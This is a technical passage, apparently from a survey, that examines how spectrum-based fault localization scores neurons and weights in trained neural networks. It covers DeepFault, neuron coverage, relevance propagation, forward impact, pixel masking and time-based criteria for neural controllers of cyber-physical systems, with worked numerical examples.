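Again the network computes the same function. But at a threshold of 0, the neuron is now active on exactly the inputs where it used to be inactive, except any where its output is 0. The count *as* swaps with *ns*, and *af* with *nf*. Suppose a tanh neuron has the same spectrum as neuron A at a threshold of 0.

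| Version | *as* | *af* | *ns* | *nf* | Tarantula | Ochiai | DStar (exponent 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 9.00 |
| Flipped | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.14 |

After the flip, the Tarantula score is (1/4) / (1/4 + 4/6) = 0.27. Flipping any tanh neuron with a score above 0.5 brings its score below 0.5, because the original neuron is active on a larger share of the failures than of the successes, and the flipped one is active on a smaller share.

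Training can produce either version, and the two are equally likely if the starting weights and biases are as likely to be positive as negative. This is because reversing the signs of a neuron's starting values reverses the signs of its trained values and changes nothing else. Chance then determines whether the neuron ends up near the top or the bottom of the list.

Equivalent programs can have different spectra too, but they consist of different statements, and a programmer wants to find the fault in the program as written. The two versions of the tanh neuron do the same job in the same place. An engineer could treat them alike by comparing the absolute value of the output with a positive threshold. Rescaling is not a problem here because tanh(*cz*) is not *c* × tanh(*z*). The sign problem has some practical importance because Lyu and colleagues list tanh among the common activation functions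 for networks that control machines.

### Neurons that respond to hard images

A neuron's activation may be associated with failure only because both depend on the kind of image. Suppose a test set has 1,000 images, and the network misclassifies 20 of the 100 images in one hard class and 18 of the other 900. One neuron is active on every image in the hard class and on no others, so *as* = 80, *af* = 20, *ns* = 882 and *nf* = 18. The neuron is active on 20/38 = 0.53 of the failing images and 80/962 = 0.08 of the passing ones, which gives it a Tarantula score of 0.86.

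This neuron may be working correctly. It is active on all 20 of the class's mislabeled images, so its output is correct evidence even where the final answer is wrong. The errors may come from weights in later layers, or from a shortage of training images for that class.

DeepFault's class-by-class analysis lowers this score to 0.5, as it did for the neuron that was active on every seven. The correction matters because activation depends heavily on class. *DeepXplore* found that an image activated, on average, about 84 of the 268 neurons in a digit classifier. Two images of the same digit shared 74.2 active neurons, and two images of different digits shared 45.9. Harel-Canada and colleagues also found that some digits activate more neurons than others. When they ranked the ten digits by neuron coverage at thresholds from 0 to 0.9, eights had an average rank of 2.1 and sixes 8.6.

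However, separating the classes accounts only for differences that the labels record. Suppose instead that all 1,000 images are sevens, and 100 of them have a bar through the stem. The network gets 20 of these crossed sevens wrong and 18 of the 900 plain ones. A neuron that is active only on the crossed sevens has the same four counts as before, so it again scores 0.86, this time within a single class. Faint ink, an unusual slant or a dark background could have the same effect.

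An engineer who suspects such a cause can divide the images further, for example into crossed and plain sevens. But each division leaves fewer failures to count in each group, and the engineer can only divide by properties someone has thought of.

Neurons that respond to hard images would tend to score high even if the real fault were elsewhere and affected every image equally. Suppose a badly trained neuron always adds 2 to the output for "1". On a clear 7, the other neurons give "7" an output of 9 and "1" an output of 6. The bad neuron raises the 6 to 8, so the label is still right. On a badly drawn 7, the other neurons give outputs of 7 and 6, and the same addition makes the label wrong. The right label on the clear 7 is a form of coincidental correctness, which is probably much more common in networks than in programs, since a bad weight can shift the outputs slightly on nearly every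 image. The bad neuron is active on both kinds of image, so it scores about 0.5, which is lower than the score of a sound neuron that responds only to badly drawn sevens.

Scoring neurons one at a time can also mislead when a failure depends on a combination of neurons. *DeepXplore* gives the example of a network that tells faces from cars. It has one neuron for noses and another for the colour red, and it might classify a clown with a red nose as a car. Suppose the test set has 500 faces, the network mislabels only the ten red-nosed clowns, and no other face contains red. The nose neuron is active on all 500 faces and scores 0.5. The red neuron is active only on the ten clowns and gets the maximum Tarantula score of 1, even though it correctly detects red and the mistake lies in how later neurons use its output.

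Real neurons are often harder to interpret than these. Harel-Canada and colleagues point to one visualization in which the things that strongly activate neurons include cats, foxes and cars.

### The dispute over neuron coverage

A larger body of evidence about activation comes from research on neuron coverage, which is used to judge how thoroughly a set of inputs tests a network. Coverage and the hit spectrum depend on the same definition of an active neuron, so objections to one may apply to the other.

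*DeepXplore* supports neuron coverage by arguing that each neuron tends to extract its own feature of the input, independently of the others. Its program alters images until several similar networks disagree about them. In three trials on handwritten digits, adding neuron coverage as a second goal made the altered images 7% to 30% more different from the originals, on average, but produced 10% to 14% fewer images on which the networks disagreed. *DeepXplore* accepts this loss because many disagreements can have the same cause.

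Doubts followed within two years. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) attributes the apparent success of high-coverage testing to the search for adversarial inputs that usually accompanies it, rather than to the coverage itself. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports the finding stated in its title.

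The study by Harel-Canada and colleagues is much larger, with 2,095 test sets of 100 images each. They created adversarial images with two standard methods, adding a term that rewards more even activation across a layer, which raises neuron coverage. They calculated how coverage correlates with the share of images that fool the network. Eight networks, two attack methods and four thresholds gave 64 correlations. Only two were strongly positive, and 33 were negative.

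The two strong positive correlations, 0.76 and 0.75, came from the same digit classifier under the same attack, at thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5. At a threshold of 0, the correlation with the same network and attack was −0.67. A similar classifier with fewer layers had weak negative correlations at all three thresholds. The conclusion about what activation indicates can therefore depend on the threshold and the network.

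But the experiment does not show that activation is unrelated to failure. The added term competes with the attack, and the average success rate of the attacks fell from 65% to 35% as the term's weight rose from zero to the maximum. This competition probably explains part of the negative correlation. Harel-Canada and colleagues stress that they found a lack of correlation, not a lack of causation, and they do not call coverage useless. They warn against making it the sole objective when generating tests.

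*Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) also compared coverage-guided testing with gradient-based methods. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) revisited that work and the doubts it had raised about whether coverage is useful.

Yuan and colleagues object to the definition itself. They argue that treating each neuron as a separate computing unit is misleading because neurons in a layer work together and their outputs often rise and fall together. To illustrate, they trained networks with only two neurons in the last layer they examined and plotted one neuron's output against the other's. In the digit classifier, the points for each digit formed a region with its own shape and position. Setting a separate threshold for each neuron divides the plot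 into only four rectangles and loses most of that structure. They propose replacing neuron coverage with a measure that has no threshold and uses the variance of each neuron's output and the covariance of each pair in a layer, which shows how far their outputs vary together.

In *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) agree that thresholds divide the outputs artificially, but defend using them to measure coverage because adding a test can then never reduce it. Adding tests can reduce variance. For example, if a neuron's outputs are 10 and −10, the variance is 100, and adding two tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. Yuan and colleagues had dealt with this by updating the measure only when it increases, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same test images 20 times, the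 lowest value was up to 10.4% below the highest.

This defence of thresholds gives little reason to use them in suspiciousness scores. Developers use a coverage measure to decide when they have tested enough, so it should not fall as they add tests. A neuron's suspiciousness score, by contrast, is supposed to fall when a new passing test activates the neuron, just as a statement's score falls when a new passing test executes it. Ranking neurons requires a threshold only because the formulas need counts.

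The experiments against coverage are also only indirect evidence against the scores. Kim and colleagues point out that coverage differs from the ability to reveal faults, since a test set of unusual cases may reveal many faults and still have low coverage. They add that nearly all the studies used adversarial images and hardly considered ordinary inputs that the network gets wrong, which are the failures that DeepFault counts. The more damaging findings for DeepFault are that results change with the threshold and that neurons in a layer do not work separately.

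*Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) still bases coverage on neuron activity, by analogy with the statements that a program runs. However, Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues, who developed DeepFault, soon began to consider what neurons contribute. In *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing* (2020), they judge a test set by how well it exercises the important parts of a network.

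### Correlation and cause

Supporters of using activation can reply that it only has to be a proxy. Eniser and colleagues describe a suspiciousness score as a way to find correlations between a neuron's behaviour and the pattern of failures. Elsewhere they go further and call the top-ranked neurons responsible for the network's poor performance, but the method can be useful without that claim.

SBFL is correlational for programs too. In the median program, lines 4 and 6 scored high only because they led to the faulty line. Navaratnarajah, Dakhama and colleagues (2026), in *Causality-Based Fault Localization*, call the method fundamentally associational and list three situations that it handles badly:

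- Several faults are each sufficient to cause the failure.
- One fault causes the failure before another has a chance to.
- A later step hides or corrects the effect of a fault.

Their alternative is to change part of the program and see whether the failing test behaves differently. A part has a responsibility of 1 if changing it alone alters the result. If at least three other parts have to change as well, its responsibility is 1/4. Trying every combination would take too long, so their tool estimates these values from a sample of changes. On a benchmark of real Java bugs, its mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the position of the faulty element) was 16% higher than that of the best existing tools that also alter code.

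An engineer could run the same kind of test in a network by setting the output of the neuron that is active only on the hard class to 0 on the 20 mislabelled images and recomputing the labels. If all 20 stayed wrong, the neuron's activity would not be necessary for those errors, despite its score of 0.86. The neuron could still be partly at fault, because other neurons may contribute enough to cause the same errors without it, as in the first situation listed above. If the labels did change, the neuron might still be working correctly, since removing correct information can also change a label.

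Lyu and colleagues take a more modest step toward identifying causes. When a machine violates its specification, they consider only a neuron's activity before the violation began, because later activity could not have caused it. This does not help with an image classifier, because the network always computes the hidden neurons before the label.

SBFL relies on correlation in both programs and neural networks, but the correlation is better supported in programs because a failing test can also rule out the statements it did not run. A failing input cannot rule out any hidden neuron, because a neuron's incoming weights and bias can cause a failure even when the neuron is inactive. The ranking of neurons therefore relies on statistical association alone.

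A weak association may still be useful. The examples and derivations above prove that a ranking can be wrong, but they do not show how often this happens in trained networks. Hard images might distort the scores only occasionally, and most badly trained neurons might cause errors while they are active. Comparing the top-ranked neurons with a random baseline can show whether the ranking contains useful information. Planting faults in known weights lets researchers measure how much worse activation performs than other criteria.

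## How have later methods changed what is counted?

An active neuron may have no effect on the network's answer. Its outgoing weights can be close to zero, or its effects through different neurons can cancel out. Some later methods therefore estimate how much a neuron or weight contributes to the output. Others still count activations but change which failures they group together.

The calculations below all use one small ReLU network and one input. Two neurons, C and D, output 1 and 2. They feed neurons E, F and G, which feed one output neuron. All biases are 0.

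| Neuron | Weight from C | Weight from D | Output | Weight to the output neuron | Amount added to the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 4 | −1 | 4 − 2 = 2 | 3 | 6 |
| F | 3 | −1 | 3 − 2 = 1 | −2 | −2 |
| G | 1 | 1 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 | 3 |

The network's output is 6 − 2 + 3 = 7. All five hidden neurons are active at a threshold of 0, so DeepFault would treat them alike on this input.

### Relevance

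Layer-wise relevance propagation is a technique for explaining a network's predictions. It starts with the value of the output neuron for the label that the network chose. It divides this value among the neurons in the layer before, in proportion to what each one added, and then divides each neuron's portion in the same way, layer by layer, until it reaches the input. If neuron *j* has output *x*ⱼ and a weight *w*ⱼₖ to neuron *k*, the rule is:

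Portion of *k*'s relevance that goes to *j* = *x*ⱼ*w*ⱼₖ / (sum of *x*ᵢ*w*ᵢₖ over all neurons *i* that feed *k*)

A neuron's relevance is the total it receives from all the neurons it feeds. In the example, E gets 6/7 of the output value of 7, which is 6. F gets −2, because it lowered the output, and G gets 3. One layer further back:

- C gets 4/2 × 6 = 12 from E, 3/1 × (−2) = −6 from F and 1/3 × 3 = 1 from G, for a total of 7.
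- D gets −2/2 × 6 = −6 from E, −2/1 × (−2) = 4 from F and 2/3 × 3 = 2 from G, for a total of 0.

The relevances in each layer add up to 7, the network's output. D has no relevance even though its output is twice C's. Raising D's output by 0.1 would lower the network's output by 0.3 through E and raise it by 0.2 through F and 0.1 through G, so the network's output would stay the same.

The rule becomes unstable when a neuron's inputs nearly cancel. If one input adds 5 and another adds −4.9, their portions are 50 and −49 times the neuron's relevance, and a slight change in either input changes both portions greatly.

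### Critical neurons and pathways

Hashemifar and colleagues combine relevance with the hit spectrum in a method called NP-SBFL, where NP stands for neural pathway. It takes a trained network and a labelled test set, as DeepFault does, and returns a set of neurons in every layer:

1. Run the network on each input and calculate every neuron's output and relevance.
2. In each layer, find the smallest set of neurons whose relevances add up to more than a fixed fraction of the output value. These are the critical neurons for that input. Hashemifar and colleagues set the fraction to 0.7.
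3. Fill in the hit spectra of the critical neurons, with an output above 0 still counting as active.
4. Score the neurons with Tarantula, Ochiai or a third formula, Barinel.
5. Take the *k* highest-scoring neurons in each layer and link them into a pathway from input to output.

In the small network, the relevances must exceed 0.7 × 7 = 4.9. E and C are each enough alone in their layers. Because the cutoff is a fraction of the output value, it adjusts to each network and input.

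Barinel is the share of failures among the inputs that activate the neuron:

Barinel = 1 − *as* / (*as* + *af*) = *af* / (*as* + *af*)

In the earlier ten-image example, at a threshold of 0, the Barinel score is 3/5 = 0.6 for neuron A and 4/10 = 0.4 for neuron B, which was active on every image. Barinel depends only on the ratio of *as* to *af*. Tarantula's ranking also depends only on this ratio if every neuron has the same total numbers of passing and failing inputs. The two formulas then rank the neurons identically, and Hashemifar and colleagues do report the same results for DeepFault under both.

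Ranking each layer separately removes DeepFault's bias toward deeper layers. It also avoids searching through pathways, which are far too numerous. A network with eight layers of 20 neurons has 20⁸, or about 26 billion, ways to pick one neuron from each layer. But NP-SBFL therefore never scores a whole pathway. Two top-ranked neurons in neighbouring layers may have a weight near zero between them, or may be active on different failures. The method also selects more neurons than DeepFault for the same *k*. With *k* = 10, it would select 80 of the 160 neurons in that network, while DeepFault would select 10.

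Exactly what NP-SBFL counts is less clear. An inactive ReLU neuron has a relevance of 0, so every critical neuron is active. If the method counted only the inputs on which a neuron was critical, every Tarantula score would be 0.5, as with literal execution.

The published pseudocode does something different, which also looks wrong. When the network labels an input correctly but the neuron is not critical, the pseudocode adds the input to the failing counts. Suppose a network gets 900 of 1,000 sevens right, and a neuron is critical on 200 of those 900. The pseudocode would count the other 700 as failures, along with the 100 real ones. This is probably a mistake in the write-up, and the program behind the results may well work differently. One consistent version would replace activation with criticality, so that *as* and *af* count the inputs on which a neuron is critical and *ns* and *nf*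 count the rest.

Even that version would miss a neuron that causes errors by staying inactive, because its relevance is 0 on the images where this happens.

### Forward impact

DeepFault and NP-SBFL both return neurons, not weights. Sohn, Kang and Yoo (2019), in *Arachne*, scored the weights directly. Their tool, also called Arachne, repairs a trained network by changing a small number of weights, and it needs a way to choose them. To limit the search, it considers only the weights that lead into the output layer. It calculates two numbers for each weight, using only inputs that the network gets wrong:

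- The gradient of the loss, which is how fast the error would change if the weight changed.
- The forward impact, which is the weight multiplied by the output of the neuron it comes from.

In the small network, the forward impacts of the last three weights are 6, −2 and 3, the same as the relevances of E, F and G.

Sohn and colleagues keep each weight's gradient and forward impact separate because the weight with the most influence on an answer is not necessarily the one that made it wrong. Their method, Arachne, first selects the weights with the largest gradients, then returns each of these that no other beats on both measures. This set is called the Pareto front. If three weights have gradients of 5, 3 and 2 and forward impacts of 1, 4 and 3, Arachne returns the first two, because the second weight beats the third on both. Arachne does not use a hit spectrum. It also does not use passing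 inputs until the repair begins, so a weight that matters equally to right and wrong answers can still reach the front.

Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SpectAcle*, put forward impact into a hit spectrum. They work with networks that control machines, where nobody can label a single control decision as right or wrong. Without a label there is no loss to calculate a gradient from, but forward impact requires only the network's own output. They also score weights in the hidden layers. Such a weight influences the output only through the neuron it feeds, so the calculation, which they credit to Sohn and colleagues, has two factors:

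Forward impact = |share × gradient|

The share is the weight times its input, divided by the sum of the absolute values of all such products for that neuron. The gradient is the rate at which the network's output changes with the neuron's output. For the six weights from C and D, the calculation gives:

| Weight | Weight × input | Share | Gradient | Forward impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C to E | 4 | 4/6 = 0.67 | 3 | 2.00 |
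| D to E | −2 | −2/6 = −0.33 | 3 | 1.00 |
| C to F | 3 | 3/5 = 0.60 | −2 | 1.20 |
| D to F | −2 | −2/5 = −0.40 | −2 | 0.80 |
| C to G | 1 | 1/3 = 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| D to G | 2 | 2/3 = 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |

The weights from D have substantial forward impacts although D's relevance is 0. Relevance adds up a neuron's effects, so they can cancel, while forward impact measures each weight separately and ignores the sign. Treating the weights separately is sensible for finding a bad one, because changing any one of D's three weights would change the output.

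Lyu and colleagues then sort the weights in each hidden layer by forward impact and count the top *k* as active. With *k* = 2, the active weights here are those from C to E and from C to F. If the input belongs to a failing test, *af* rises for these two weights and *nf* rises for the other four. A controller makes many decisions during one test, so the method repeats these steps for each one. It then outputs a list of weights with their suspiciousness scores.

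Ranking the weights instead of applying a threshold makes exactly *k* weights in each layer active at any time. A layer therefore cannot count as entirely active or entirely inactive, as it does when a threshold is below or above every output. But a weight can drop out of the top *k* just because other weights have gained impact, and *k* weights count as active even when the whole layer has little influence.

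### What forward impact fixes and what it leaves

The previous section used two tests, each of which rewrites a network without changing what it computes. Forward impact passes one and fails the other.

Flipping the signs of all the weights into and out of a tanh neuron reverses the sign of the gradient and of every share. Taking absolute values removes both changes, so each weight's forward impact stays the same. This is useful for controllers, which often use tanh, because counting a neuron as active when its activation is above 0 gives the original and flipped neurons opposite counts.

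Rescaling a ReLU neuron does change forward impact. Multiplying the weights into E by 4 and dividing the weight out of it by 4 leaves the network's output at 7. The shares also stay the same, since the numerator and denominator both grow fourfold, but the gradient falls from 3 to 0.75. The forward impact of the weight from C to E therefore falls from 2.00 to 0.50, and the weight drops from first place to fourth. Relevance stays the same, because E's output is now 8 and its outgoing weight is 0.75, so their product is still 6. Multiplying each forward impact by the neuron's own output would cancel the effect of rescaling in the same way.

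The formula can also assign impact to the weights leading into an inactive neuron. If the weight from D to E were −3, E would have a sum of 4 − 6 = −2 and an output of 0. The gradient is taken with respect to E's output, so it would still be 3, and the two incoming weights would have forward impacts of 1.2 and 1.8 even though neither contributed to the network's answer on that input. These scores are wrong as measures of contribution, but they give the method a chance of finding a neuron that is wrongly inactive. If the cause is a bad bias, the ranking can at most point to the right neuron, because Lyu and colleagues score only weights.

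### Which failures to count together

The choice of which failures to count can change a ranking as much as the choice of criterion. In DeepFault, Eniser and colleagues group errors by true class, so a 7 labelled "1" and a 7 labelled "2" both count as failures on sevens. In *What to Blame?*, Duran, Zhang and colleagues (2021) developed a variant that also looks separately at each pairing of a true class with a wrong label, such as sevens labelled "1".

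Separating the pairs helps when different mistakes have different causes, because a common mistake can mask a rare one. In this invented example, the network labels 900 of 1,000 sevens correctly, 80 as "1" and 20 as "2". The first three columns of figures give the number of images that activate each neuron. The last three give its Tarantula score. A score for only one kind of error leaves out the images with the other kind.

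| Neuron | Right (900) | Labelled "1" (80) | Labelled "2" (20) | Score, all errors | Score, "1" only | Score, "2" only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 180 | 0 | 18 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.82 |
| K | 180 | 72 | 2 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| L | 180 | 50 | 12 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.75 |

J is active on nearly all the sevens that the network misclassifies as twos. When all the errors are counted together, the 80 sevens misclassified as ones add to J's *nf*, its score drops below 0.5, and it ranks last, so an engineer using that list would probably miss J. In the separate ranking for sevens misclassified as twos, J ranks first.

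Ranking neurons separately for each pair of classes leaves fewer failures per ranking. Ten classes give 90 pairs, so the average is fewer than four errors per pair for DeepFault's most accurate MNIST network and about 33 for its least accurate CIFAR-10 network. Errors are also unevenly distributed, so some pairs would have plenty and others none. When a pair has only one or two failures, many neurons will have the same *af* and the ranking will depend mostly on *as*.

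Rashedi and Schupp want to alter images so that the network gives them one particular label, the target class *t*. They therefore count only samples "of class *t*" and expect the scores to reflect mistakes in favour of that class. They do not make clear whether these samples truly belong to class *t* or are only assigned to it by the network.

If the images are those that truly belong to the class, the method uses one row of the grid, as DeepFault does. With zero as the target, the failures would be zeros that the network classified as other digits. If the images are those that the network assigned to the class, the method uses one column, and the failures would be other digits that the network classified as zeros. The second reading fits the stated aim better.

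However, counting a whole column can give high scores to neurons that merely distinguish the digits, because the passing images are all zeros and the failing images are all other digits. Suppose the network correctly labels 980 zeros and also gives that label to 30 other digits, 15 of them sixes. A neuron that responds to sixes is active on those 15 and on 10 of the real zeros. Its failing share is 0.5, its passing share is about 0.01, and its Tarantula score is 0.98. Yet the neuron detected the sixes correctly, and raising its output might make an image look less like a zero. Counting each pair separately avoids this problem, provided the passing images come from the same true class as the failing ones.

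### Ranking pixels by hiding them

The methods above all analyse the network's behaviour as observed. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks Using Spectrum-Based Fault Localization*, Sun, Chockler and colleagues (2019) applied the same formulas to the pixels of a single image, with the experimenter controlling what varies. Their tool, PROTOZOA, looks for a small set of pixels that is sufficient for the network to give the image its label, whether or not that label is right.

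PROTOZOA makes many copies of the image and masks randomly chosen pixels in each by setting them to the background colour. A copy passes if the network gives it the same label as the original and fails if the label changes. The tool starts by masking a random share of the pixels, then masks slightly more after each copy that passes and slightly fewer after each that fails. This keeps the numbers of passing and failing copies roughly balanced. Balance matters especially for Wong-II, one of the tool's four formulas, because it is *af* − *as* and does not adjust for the totals.

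After scoring the pixels, the tool starts from a fully masked image and restores pixels in ranked order until the network gives the original label again. The restored pixels are the explanation, and for most images they make up about 10% of the total. Some may be unnecessary, because a pixel restored early can become redundant later. Checking every combination to find a minimal set would take time exponential in the number of pixels, while ranking takes time proportional to the number of copies and the size of the image.

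To see how the counts work, divide an image of a 7 into three regions and suppose the network needs only the top bar to recognize it. Six copies give these results:

| Copy | Masked regions | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | bar | changed |
| 2 | stem | same |
| 3 | background | same |
| 4 | bar, background | changed |
| 5 | stem, background | same |
| 6 | bar, stem | changed |

If a masked region counts as active, the bar has *af* = 3, *as* = 0 and *nf* = 0, so its Ochiai score is 1. The stem and the background each have *af* = 1, *as* = 2 and *nf* = 2, so they score 1 / √(3 × 3) = 0.33, and the bar correctly ranks first. Sun and colleagues instead define an unmasked pixel as active. Under that definition, the bar would have *af* = 0 and score 0, while the other two regions would score 0.67. Since the tool is supposed to rank the most important pixels first, the printed definitions probably swap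 the masked and unmasked cases.

Random masking makes these counts much better evidence of cause than the counts for neurons. The red neuron in the clown example was active only when the image contained a red nose, so its activity could not be separated from everything else about those images. PROTOZOA keeps the image the same and hides pixels at random. If the label changes more often when a certain pixel is hidden, hiding it is probably part of the reason. Heavily masked copies fail more often, and any given pixel is more likely to be hidden in them, so even a pixel with no influence will be somewhat associated with failure. But this affects all pixels equally and should not change their order much.

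The scores still measure only the effect of masking pixels with the background colour. A pixel that already has that colour can never appear important, even if the network relies on that area being empty to tell a 7 from a 9. Sun and colleagues tested the explanations by using them to create adversarial images from photographs in ImageNet, a large image collection. This produced more adversarial images than using explanations from SHAP, a method based on game theory that gives each pixel an importance value. Hashemifar and colleagues report that a later tool, DeepCover, also uses statistical fault localization to produce heat maps of the input.

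The same design could extend the earlier test, which set one hidden neuron's output to 0. An experimenter would run a misclassified image many times, each time setting the outputs of a random group of neurons to 0, and count for each neuron how often the label became correct when that neuron was in the group. This would take hundreds or thousands of runs per image, whereas DeepFault needs one.

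## How are neurons scored when the network controls a machine?

Adaptive cruise control adjusts a car's speed to keep it a safe distance from the car ahead. A neural network doing this job receives the speed and position of both cars at each time step and outputs one number, the acceleration. The car carries out the command, its speed and the gap change, and the new values become part of the network's next input. Engineers call the controlled machine the plant, and the plant and its controller together a cyber-physical system. In the running example, the gap must never fall below 10 metres.

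Lyu and colleagues give three reasons why DeepFault cannot rank the neurons of such a network:

- No single control action has a correct label. Holding a steady speed with a gap of 30 metres is fine if the car ahead speeds up and dangerous if it brakes.
- A failure follows from a sequence of actions. The gap shrinks over several seconds, and the network issues many commands in that time.
- Nobody can judge the network apart from the plant. The same commands might be safe in a car with strong brakes and unsafe in a heavier one.

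In their SpectAcle experiments, Lyu and colleagues judge each run as a whole by checking whether the plant behaved as it should. They could have labelled each step instead, because they trained most of the networks to imitate a conventional controller, whose command could serve as the right answer. But the network would constantly differ from that controller in small ways that are not mistakes, such as braking slightly earlier. Lyu and colleagues attribute every failed run to the network, which is fair only if a better controller could have avoided the failure.

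### Writing down what counts as a failure

A program can check a run automatically only if the requirement is exact. Lyu and colleagues write it in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time. The rule for the cruise control is:

always[0, 50] (*d* ≥ 10)

Here *d* is the gap in metres and the brackets give the period in seconds. "Always" requires *d* ≥ 10 to be true at every instant of the period. The language also has the time operators "eventually", which requires a condition to hold at least once in a period, and "until", which requires one condition to hold up to the moment another becomes true. Engineers can join conditions with "and", "or" and "not", and place one time operator inside another.

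The two cruise control rules in the experiments are stricter than the simple one. One adds a reaction distance of 1.4 times the car's speed *v* and a speed limit:

always[0, 50] (*d* ≥ 10 + 1.4*v* and *v* ≤ 30)

At 20 metres per second, the gap must therefore be at least 38 metres. The other rule tolerates a short gap if the car corrects it within five seconds:

always[0, 45] (if *d* < 12 + 1.4*v*, then eventually[0, 5] (*d* ≥ 12 + 1.4*v*))

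The inner period starts when the gap becomes too short. The outer period stops at 45 seconds, which leaves five seconds for recovery before the run ends at 50.

Signal temporal logic can also measure robustness, which is how far a run is from breaking a rule or, if negative, how far it goes past the limit. For the simple rule, robustness is the smallest value of *d* − 10 during the run. If the smallest gap is 12.5 metres, the robustness is 2.5, and if it is 7 metres, the robustness is −3. The spectra use only the sign, so a run in which the gap briefly falls to 9.9 metres counts as one failure, the same as a run that ends in a collision.

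### Tactical: one entry for each run

Lyu and colleagues call their method for ranking neurons Tactical. A test is a simulated drive in which the car ahead speeds up and slows down in a set pattern. For each test, Tactical does the following:

1. Simulate the network and the plant together, and record every neuron's output at every time step.
2. Check the run against the specification. If the run fails, find the time τ at which the violation begins. If it passes, set τ to the end of the run.
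3. Decide for each neuron whether it was active between time 0 and τ, by a criterion chosen in advance.
4. Add 1 to the neuron's *as*, *af*, *ns* or *nf*.

After the last test, Tactical scores and ranks the neurons as DeepFault does. Each run, however long, adds exactly one entry to each neuron's spectrum.

DeepFault needs only one comparison to determine whether a neuron is active, because an image produces one output per neuron. In a simulated drive, each neuron produces a series of outputs, so Lyu and colleagues define eight criteria for determining from the series whether the neuron is active. Some use a threshold *h*, some use a length of time Δ, and some compare the neuron with the rest of its layer.

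As an invented example, take a layer of three neurons and record their outputs every half second:

| Neuron | 0 s | 0.5 s | 1 s | 1.5 s | 2 s | 2.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Q | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| R | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.45 |

The next table applies all eight criteria with *h* = 0.5, Δ = 1 second and *k* = 1.

| Criterion | The neuron is active if, at some point before τ, its output ... | P | Q | R |
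|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant activation | exceeds *h* | yes | yes | no |
| Instant top-*k* | is among the *k* largest in its layer | yes | yes | no |
| Persistent activation | stays above *h* for a time Δ | no | yes | no |
| Persistent top-*k* | stays among the *k* largest in its layer for a time Δ | no | yes | no |
| Positive change | rises by more than *h* within a time Δ | yes | no | no |
| Negative change | falls by more than *h* within a time Δ | yes | no | no |
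| Monotonic increase | rises without a pause for a time Δ | yes | no | yes |
| Monotonic decrease | falls without a pause for a time Δ | yes | no | no |

P has a brief spike, which satisfies six of the criteria. Q is high throughout and satisfies the other two as well as both instant criteria. R climbs too slowly to meet any criterion except monotonic increase.

Writing *o*(*t*) for the neuron's output at time *t*, the exact conditions for three of the criteria are:

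- **Instant activation:** there is a time *t* in [0, τ] with *o*(*t*) > *h*.
- **Persistent activation:** there is a time *t* in [0, τ − Δ] such that *o*(*t*′) > *h* for every *t*′ in [*t*, *t* + Δ].
- **Positive change:** there is a time *t* in [0, τ − Δ], and there are two times *t*₁ < *t*₂ in [*t*, *t* + Δ], with *o*(*t*₂) − *o*(*t*₁) > *h*.

The criteria are based on the idea that different patterns of activity may produce different kinds of command. A neuron that stays active may contribute to a constant command, such as steady braking. A neuron whose output changes quickly may contribute to a short one, such as a tap on the brake.

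### Where the eight criteria come from

The criteria began as measures of test coverage. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues proposed four of them in *Time-Aware Coverage Criteria for Testing of AI-Enabled Hybrid Control Systems* and tried them on adaptive cruise control. *FalsifAI*, also by Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, extended the set to eight, in the same three groups: conditions at an instant, conditions over an interval, and conditions on the change in output.

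FalsifAI is a tool for falsification, the search for an input that makes a system break its specification. Ordinary falsification tools repeatedly alter the input to lower the robustness until it becomes negative. They don't look at activity inside the network, and the search can get stuck around inputs that all lead to similar behaviour. FalsifAI adds an outer loop that keeps any input producing a new pattern of neuron activity, then searches near that input for a violation. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes it as the first coverage-guided falsification method for systems with neural network controllers.

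*Towards Building Reliable AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lyu, 2023) still described fault localization for these systems as unstudied and suggested looking for useful patterns in the controller's internal states. Tactical does this by reusing the coverage criteria, but checks them separately in each test.

### How the settings affect the counts

Lyu and colleagues tried setting the threshold *h* at 0%, 5% and 10% of the way up the range of recorded neuron outputs. They tried 0.5, 1 and 1.5 seconds for Δ, because all of their plants change behaviour on a scale of about a second.

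The effect of setting *h* at or near the bottom of the range depends on the activation function. With ReLU the bottom is normally 0, so instant activation requires a positive output and any rise counts as positive change. With tanh the lowest output may be close to −1. If *h* is −0.9, almost every neuron meets the instant criterion, and even a neuron with a constant output meets the formula for positive change, because its change of 0 is greater than −0.9. Nearly all the neurons would then have the same counts.

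The two rewritings from the earlier section, which leave a network's answers unchanged, also affect these criteria. Flipping a tanh neuron turns every rise in its output into a fall, so a neuron that was active by positive change becomes active by negative change. Rescaling a ReLU neuron can move it across the threshold in four of the criteria and change its rank in the layer in the two top-*k* criteria. Rescaling does not affect the monotonic criteria, because they depend only on the direction of change.

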